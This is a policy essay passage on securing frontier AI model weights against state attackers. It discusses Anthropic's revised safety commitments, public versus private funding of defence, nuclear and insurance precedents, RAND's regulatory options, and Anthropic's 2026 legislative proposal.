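Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, defended it in an essay. One justification, as Williams and Freund summarise it, is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit how capable its models were, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced the company to adopt very costly protections or pause. Less than nine months after removing that penalty, Anthropic announced that it had met the research threshold. This fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because AI research also sped up during those months.

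Karnofsky also stressed how much effort the existing protections had taken, and said that standards such as SL5 were not currently possible. That is a good reason not to promise SL5, but a weaker one for moving SL4 to the recommendations, because RAND called only SL5 impossible and described SL4 as a heavy burden on productivity. The main argument against promising SL4 is that a developer would be at a disadvantage if it adopted the standard and its competitors did not.

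Anthropic has replaced the old commitments with public goals that it considers ambitious but achievable. It hopes its staff will keep working towards them to avoid the embarrassment of missing one. These goals may motivate people better than a standard they think they cannot reach, but missing a goal no longer obliges the company to stop.

Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause, because they thought it made the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning to governments, whereas a report of high risk from a company that carried on anyway would attract less attention. They worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

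They came to see it more favourably, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep, and they note that Anthropic lowered none of its existing protections. But they argue that it could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum budget or headcount for its safety goals. This seems to be their best criticism. A minimum security budget would take money but little research time, so fear of falling behind is a poor reason to leave it out.

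Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic used to start from strong protections and could lower them if competitors did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. This change could decide the outcome of the two-developer game. If both developers follow the old rule, they start by waiting and neither has a reason to stop, whereas under the new rule they start by hurrying and neither slows down until the other does. The old rule is better only if developers can afford to start from strong protections, and Anthropic had concluded that meeting some of its commitments alone would cost too much.

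### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic still promises to do more in three situations. Two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research.

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
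- **All its close competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that case, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary.
- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

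Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay covers the most important case in a race, where several developers are close together and at least one has weak security. A single careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the second promise. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it does not commit to doing so.

Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Competition is part of the reason, because developers that keep research secrets from one another cannot easily tell who is ahead. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let outsiders study confidential data on its research, but it removed most of the evidence they found most informative from the published version. It said it did so to protect confidential information that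 could speed up other developers.

Other developers' promises have a similar form. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted safety frameworks since Anthropic published the first, and many of these frameworks are modelled on Anthropic's. Anthropic's risk reports explain in a structured way why it decided to go ahead with its models, which no other frontier developer did when Williams and Freund wrote in early 2026. However, Anthropic's public promise on SL4 remains conditional.

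Outside evaluators could make conditional promises more useful. Amodei says Anthropic has unilaterally committed to giving evaluators access similar to that of employees, and has begun working with them. If its competitors did the same and the evaluations covered security, the evaluators could tell each company whether the others were keeping their promises, without revealing how the others' defences worked.

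## Who should defend companies against states

Outside evaluators can tell developers whether their rivals are keeping a promise, but they cannot force anyone to keep it. A government could do so by requiring the same security of every developer. It could also provide part of the defense itself or pay for it. People were debating how to divide this work between governments and companies long before AI.

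### Who should act and who should pay

National defence is the textbook example of a public good, something one person can use without leaving less of it for others. If the American government deterred a foreign intelligence service from stealing AI models, every developer would be safer, including those that contributed nothing. Developers therefore have little reason to pay for deterrence themselves, and taxpayers normally fund it. The argument for public funding is weaker for the locks on one company's data centre, which don't protect its competitors' models.

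*The Costs of Accidents* (1970), by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, develops the principle that the burden of preventing a harm should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. That is usually the developer, which controls its own networks and knows how its staff work. But a developer can't redesign a chip, and it has no access to government files that might link a job applicant to a foreign spy agency. The principle therefore assigns some security measures to developers, some to their suppliers and some to the state.

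Many people also think those who profit from a risk should pay to control it. This arrangement seems fair and discourages projects that are not worth their full cost. If taxpayers paid to guard dangerous models, a developer might build one that earned less than it cost to protect.

The party that does the security work need not pay for it. Suppose a measure would cost $50 million if a developer carried it out and $200 million if the government did, and would save the developer $30 million in expected losses and everyone else $90 million. The developer should do the work, but it would lose $20 million by volunteering. A law could require the measure, or the government could offer a subsidy of slightly more than $20 million. Both would give the same protection this year, but in the long run the subsidy would make dangerous models cheaper to develop than the law would, so developers would probably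 build more of them.

Liability is harder to arrange when a state is the attacker, because courts can rarely collect damages from a foreign spy agency. In *Optimal Liability for Terrorism*, Lakdawalla and Talley (2006) derived the best liability rule for terrorist attacks, but it often made unlikely defendants pay unlikely plaintiffs, so courts would struggle to build it from existing law. They preferred a public insurance pool for potential targets, with direct compensation for victims. A pool for AI developers would need to charge less to those with better security, since a flat premium would give a careless developer no reason to improve.

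### When public protection replaces private effort

Public protection may also lead companies to spend less of their own money. Hickey, Mongrain and colleagues (2015), in *Private Protection and Public Policing*, study this with a model of burglary. The government decides how much to spend on police, households decide whether to buy protection, and potential thieves then decide whether to steal. A household with wealth w buys protection at price F if

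c × Δ(u) × w/H ≥ F

Here c is the number of active thieves, H is the number of households, and Δ(u) is the average share of a household's wealth that protection saves from each thief when the government spends u on police. More policing normally lowers c, which makes private protection less worthwhile, but it can raise or lower Δ.

Bars on a window are a substitute for policing, because they work without the police and are less useful where the police already limit how much thieves take. A burglar alarm is a complement to policing, because it achieves little unless someone responds. When burglars robbed a vault in London's Hatton Garden in April 2015, the alarm went off but the police did not respond.

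The same distinction applies to companies. Suppose two companies each have a 20% chance of a serious attack in a year and would lose $10 million if it succeeded. One is considering a filter that blocks malicious traffic and the other an alarm that detects intruders, each costing $200,000 a year.

| Company's measure | Government help | Attack succeeds without the company's measure | Attack succeeds with it | What the measure saves the company |
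|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | None | 50% | 20% | $600,000 |
| Filter | Government filters traffic too | 20% | 15% | $100,000 |
| Alarm | None | 50% | 45% | $100,000 |
| Alarm | Government response team | 50% | 20% | $600,000 |

Once the government filters traffic, the first company drops its own filter. Attacks still succeed 20% of the time, so public money has replaced private money without making the company safer. The response team instead makes the alarm worth buying, and the success rate falls from 50% to 20%.

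The response team might also discourage attackers. If it cut the chance of an attack from 20% to 3%, the alarm would save only $90,000, less than before the team existed. Hickey and colleagues therefore distinguish "gross" from "net" complements. Public protection and a private measure are gross complements if the protection makes the measure more useful against a given number of criminals. They are net complements if this gain also outweighs the fall in crime. States are harder to discourage than criminals, so the fall in attacks should matter less. Government help that makes a company's own defences work better against a state is therefore more likely to encourage private spending than to replace it.

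*Optimal solution to cybercrimes* (Majuca, 2014) applies similar reasoning to hacking. In its model, firms pay for their own defences and for information that all firms can use, such as lists of software flaws, while the government pays for law enforcement. Spending is socially optimal when the last dollar spent on each of the three brings the same benefit. Left alone, firms spend too little on both defences and information, and they generally spend even less when enforcement increases. Majuca concludes that the government should limit enforcement so that firms protect themselves.

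That conclusion assumes that enforcement makes private defences less useful. When public and private protection are net complements, Hickey and colleagues find that the government has the opposite incentive, to spend more on public protection because it encourages private effort. A government also doesn't need to ration police if it can influence firms directly. A subsidy for private protection would work in Hickey and colleagues' model, and a security mandate could serve the same purpose.

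Evidence from ordinary policing suggests that it would be risky for governments to withhold protection from companies. *Private and Public Security* (Mongrain and Pazzona, 2026) studied cuts to police numbers in England and Wales between 2009 and 2019. For each £1 the cuts saved on officers, spending on private security rose by only about £0.41. In wealthier and more unequal areas, police and private security were complements, meaning that they tended to rise and fall together. Police reduced every type of crime, whereas private security affected only property crime. Companies may respond differently in computer security, but a government that withdrew protection could not count on them to replace it.

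### The nuclear rule

American law has divided responsibility for defending against attacks by states between companies and the government before. In the 1960s, an objector argued that two reactors planned at Turkey Point in Florida should be able to withstand an attack from Cuba. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated nuclear power, rejected this and in 1967 adopted a general rule (now 10 CFR 50.13) that excuses plant operators from designing against attacks by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". The Commission reasoned that defending the country was the job of the military and the security agencies, and that civilian companies could not sensibly predict an enemy's attack and design against it.

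Despite this exemption, operators must still defend against the "design basis threat", which includes a cyberattack and an assault by trained, armed attackers with help from an insider. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the present regulator, sets this threat at roughly the most that a private guard force could reasonably be expected to defeat. In 2007 it left out deliberate crashes by airliners, which it considered a matter for aviation security and the military. Operators pay for their guards and taxpayers pay for the armed forces, but the regulator decides where the operators' duty ends. It can suspend the licence of an operator that falls short.

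The exemption suits attacks that the armed forces can see and respond to. Bombing a reactor would risk a war, but a state might copy a model's weights without being noticed, and the armed forces don't guard developers' networks. If developers were excused from defending themselves against states, probably nobody else would defend them. Developers also can't adjust their defences to the attacker's nationality, because a company under attack rarely knows who is responsible.

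The design basis threat is a better precedent because it defines an operator's duty by the strength of the attack, much as RAND's security levels do. A regulator could require developers to stop attacks up to the strength that SL4 describes and make the government responsible for stronger ones. But the government would need a way to stop those attacks, for instance by running or guarding the facility itself.

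### What insurers refuse to cover

Insurers have tried to distinguish attacks by states from ordinary attacks. After NotPetya, the American drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike action by a government. New Jersey's courts sided with Merck, most recently on appeal in 2023. They read the exclusion as covering military action and found that it did not apply to an attack on a drug company through accounting software. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could rule.

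Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, had meanwhile told its members to write clearer exclusions. Since March 2023, their standalone cyber policies have had to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's security or ability to function. An insurer can spread the cost of separate break-ins over many clients, but a single attack on a whole country could produce claims from most of them at once.

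An insurance exclusion gives a company more reason to spend on security, because the company has to bear the loss itself. Suppose the firm in the worked example had insurance for half its loss, at a premium that did not depend on its defences. It would do best to spend about $448,000 on security, and an exclusion would raise that to $675,000. The incentive is weaker if the firm expects the government to step in where insurers will not, as Britain did with its loan guarantee for Jaguar Land Rover.

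These exclusions may matter little to a developer. Secretly copying a model would not usually stop a country from functioning, so the Lloyd's exclusion would probably not apply. Even when no exclusion applies, cyber policies usually don't cover the value of stolen trade secrets, and insurers don't pay for harm to third parties unless the developer is liable for it.

### What American governments have promised

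American companies mostly defend their own networks, even against states, as the legal scholar Kristen Eichensehr describes in *Public-Private Cybersecurity* (2017). She finds that they also do work usually expected of a government, such as publicly identifying state hackers and helping to dismantle networks of hijacked computers. The government sometimes acts like a customer, for example by buying information about software flaws. Much of this system developed informally, and Eichensehr worries that it lacks the accountability and openness people expect of public bodies.

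The Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 proposed to move responsibility for cybersecurity from individuals and small organisations to those best placed to reduce the risk, and to make software companies liable if they neglected reasonable precautions. The liability proposal needed a new law, which Congress had not passed when the administration left office. The Trump administration's strategy of March 2026 puts more weight on disrupting attackers, including through offensive operations, and on lighter regulation.

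The 2023 strategy is close to Calabresi's principle, since software companies and their customers pay for security. The 2026 strategy treats security more as national defence, which taxpayers fund. Disrupting attackers could protect many companies at once, but neither strategy guarantees that the government will keep a foreign intelligence service out of a particular company's network.

### Free help for defence suppliers

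Companies that supply the military get more direct help. Mitch and colleagues list free services, including threat intelligence and penetration testing from the National Security Agency (NSA) and malware analysis from the Department of Defense. Taxpayers pay for these services, and each supplier decides whether to use them. Suppliers must meet the security terms of their contracts, but they can recover some of the cost through their prices.

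Much of this help complements private spending. A government team that imitates a foreign attacker, using classified knowledge of its methods, can show a company which weaknesses matter, but the company still has to fix them. Mitch and colleagues suggest offering AI developers such tests and help vetting staff.

Sharing intelligence has worked less well. Interviewees complained to Mitch and colleagues that the government sometimes shared irrelevant information and that too many agencies were involved. One said companies received too much technical detail that they could find themselves, and too little about which states were targeting them and how seriously. Knowing this would help a developer's board decide how much to spend on security.

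Developers also share warnings with one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with six members, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its director, Meserole (2026), told Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* that strengthening existing channels would be faster than creating new ones. He also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law. Removing that legal doubt would be an easy way to increase sharing.

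### RAND's four options

Mitch and colleagues studied how American regulators and industry bodies enforce security in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals, electricity and health care. They then designed three systems of binding rules for AI developers and a fourth option that relies on voluntary cooperation. The table adds who would decide and who would pay under each option.

| Option | Who sets the standard | Who pays | Security and compliance | Burden on industry |
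|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | Congress and a regulator in the Department of Commerce | All developers of high-risk models, and taxpayers for the regulator | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation for federal use | The White House budget office and the federal purchasing agency | Developers that want federal customers | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium led by developers | Its members | Medium to low | Light |
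| Self-regulation with government help | Each developer | Developers, and taxpayers for shared services | Low | Light |

The enforced standards would apply most strictly to models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations. Their developers would have to show that they could stop sophisticated states from stealing or altering the weights, and would face government penetration tests. Yet Mitch and colleagues envision security of roughly SL3 to SL4. Only the option for federal use would require SL5, and only for models that handle secret data or inform military decisions. A developer could avoid that requirement by declining such work.

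The suggested fines may be too small to change a developer's mind. A critical failure would bring a fine of $10 million plus, for example, $5 million a day until the developer fixed it. In the earlier example, a developer that delayed its model for a month while its rivals went ahead lost $300 million. The fine would take 58 days to reach that amount. The regulator's power to halt training would probably matter more, because a halt would take away the time the developer was trying to save.

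A regulator also needs staff and lasting legal powers. The number of investigators enforcing American health privacy rules fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, and was 60 at one point, while breaches and complaints rose. The law authorizing the security rules for chemical plants expired in 2023, so the government can no longer enforce them.

Industry certification may not work without penalties. The North American electricity industry ran a voluntary scheme for years, but some companies ignored its standards until Congress made penalties possible in 2005. Cooperation works better in Majuca's model, where firms that set their security jointly reach the social optimum when attacks only destroy value and give the hacker nothing. But the firms are the only victims in that model. A consortium of AI developers could agree on the security level that was best for its members and still ignore the harm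 a stolen AI model would do to everyone else.

Mitch and colleagues could not determine which existing system produces the best security, because companies publish too little about their performance, so the ratings are informed judgements. They still fit the incentives, since only the first option binds a developer that would rather not take part.

### The case against mandates

Opponents of mandates argue that developers already want to protect their models, and that the United States will stay ahead by innovating quickly while export controls slow China. The first argument is weaker, because developers' self-interest doesn't account for the losses that theft causes other people. On speed, a rule that binds every American developer solves the collective action problem among them but doesn't slow their Chinese competitors. Its effect on the American lead depends on how much theft it prevents.

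Mitch and colleagues add that strict rules could keep small companies out of the market, and that officials may not understand fast-changing AI systems well enough to regulate them. A threshold based on a model's capability or training would spare most small companies. The lack of expertise is harder to fix. Officials went more than a decade without updating the cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, and some plants found that it no longer applied to them. Majuca points out that officials also cannot use profits or losses to judge whether a rule was worthwhile, and may push companies to overspend.

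These objections apply most strongly to rules that require particular products. A regulator could instead specify the result, such as stopping an attacker with given resources, and let developers choose how to achieve it. Government testers could then try to break in. If they succeeded, the developer would have fallen short of the standard, though their failure would not prove that a state would also fail.

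Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, goes much further. He compares frontier developers to private nuclear facilities and proposes government-audited data centres, security clearances and state secrecy for the riskiest models. But the comparison also weakens his case, because the 1967 rule leaves defence against enemy attacks to the government. Arnold partly allows for this by describing security spending as a joint investment with the government.

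Public money seems easiest to justify when no developer would gain enough from a project to pay for it alone, as with designing a tamper-resistant device for storing weights. It is harder to justify for fences and guards that protect one company's models, unless the government wants more security than customers would ever pay for.

### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic's legislative proposal of June 2026 would impose binding security duties on AI developers but let them design their own defences. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Each would need a security programme that was robust against both outsiders and insiders and "scaled to the consequences of compromise". Developers would have to describe their programmes to the public in general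 terms and give a government agency the details on request. They would also have to test their defences regularly and tell the agency what kinds of weakness they had found and whether they had fixed them.

The developer would pay for all this. The agency would receive a great deal of information but would have less power over security than the regulator in RAND's first option. Anthropic's proposal doesn't require developers to reach a particular security level or stop a particular class of attacker. It lists civil penalties for failing to run evaluations, publish a safety framework or report incidents, but not for having a weak security programme. The agency might be able to act if an evaluator found that poor security made a model catastrophically dangerous. Developers would have 15 days after discovering a theft of weights to report it, compared with 72 hours under RAND's option.

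Anthropic is more specific about outside evaluators. Each developer would have to engage at least one to read the full version of its risk report and publish a review. Anthropic warns that developers might shop around for a lenient evaluator, so it suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, and that taxpayers or a common industry fund pay them. These safeguards would suit security audits equally well, but the required reviews cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research, with no separate category for theft of weights.

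### Auditors under the White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, also relies on outside auditors, but it is voluntary. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. The companies will presumably pay these auditors themselves, the arrangement most open to the shopping around that Anthropic warned about.

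How much the audits improve security will depend on what the auditors check. An auditor that only confirms a company follows its own policy could approve a company whose policy makes no attempt to stop state attackers. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls could require more, but they are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.
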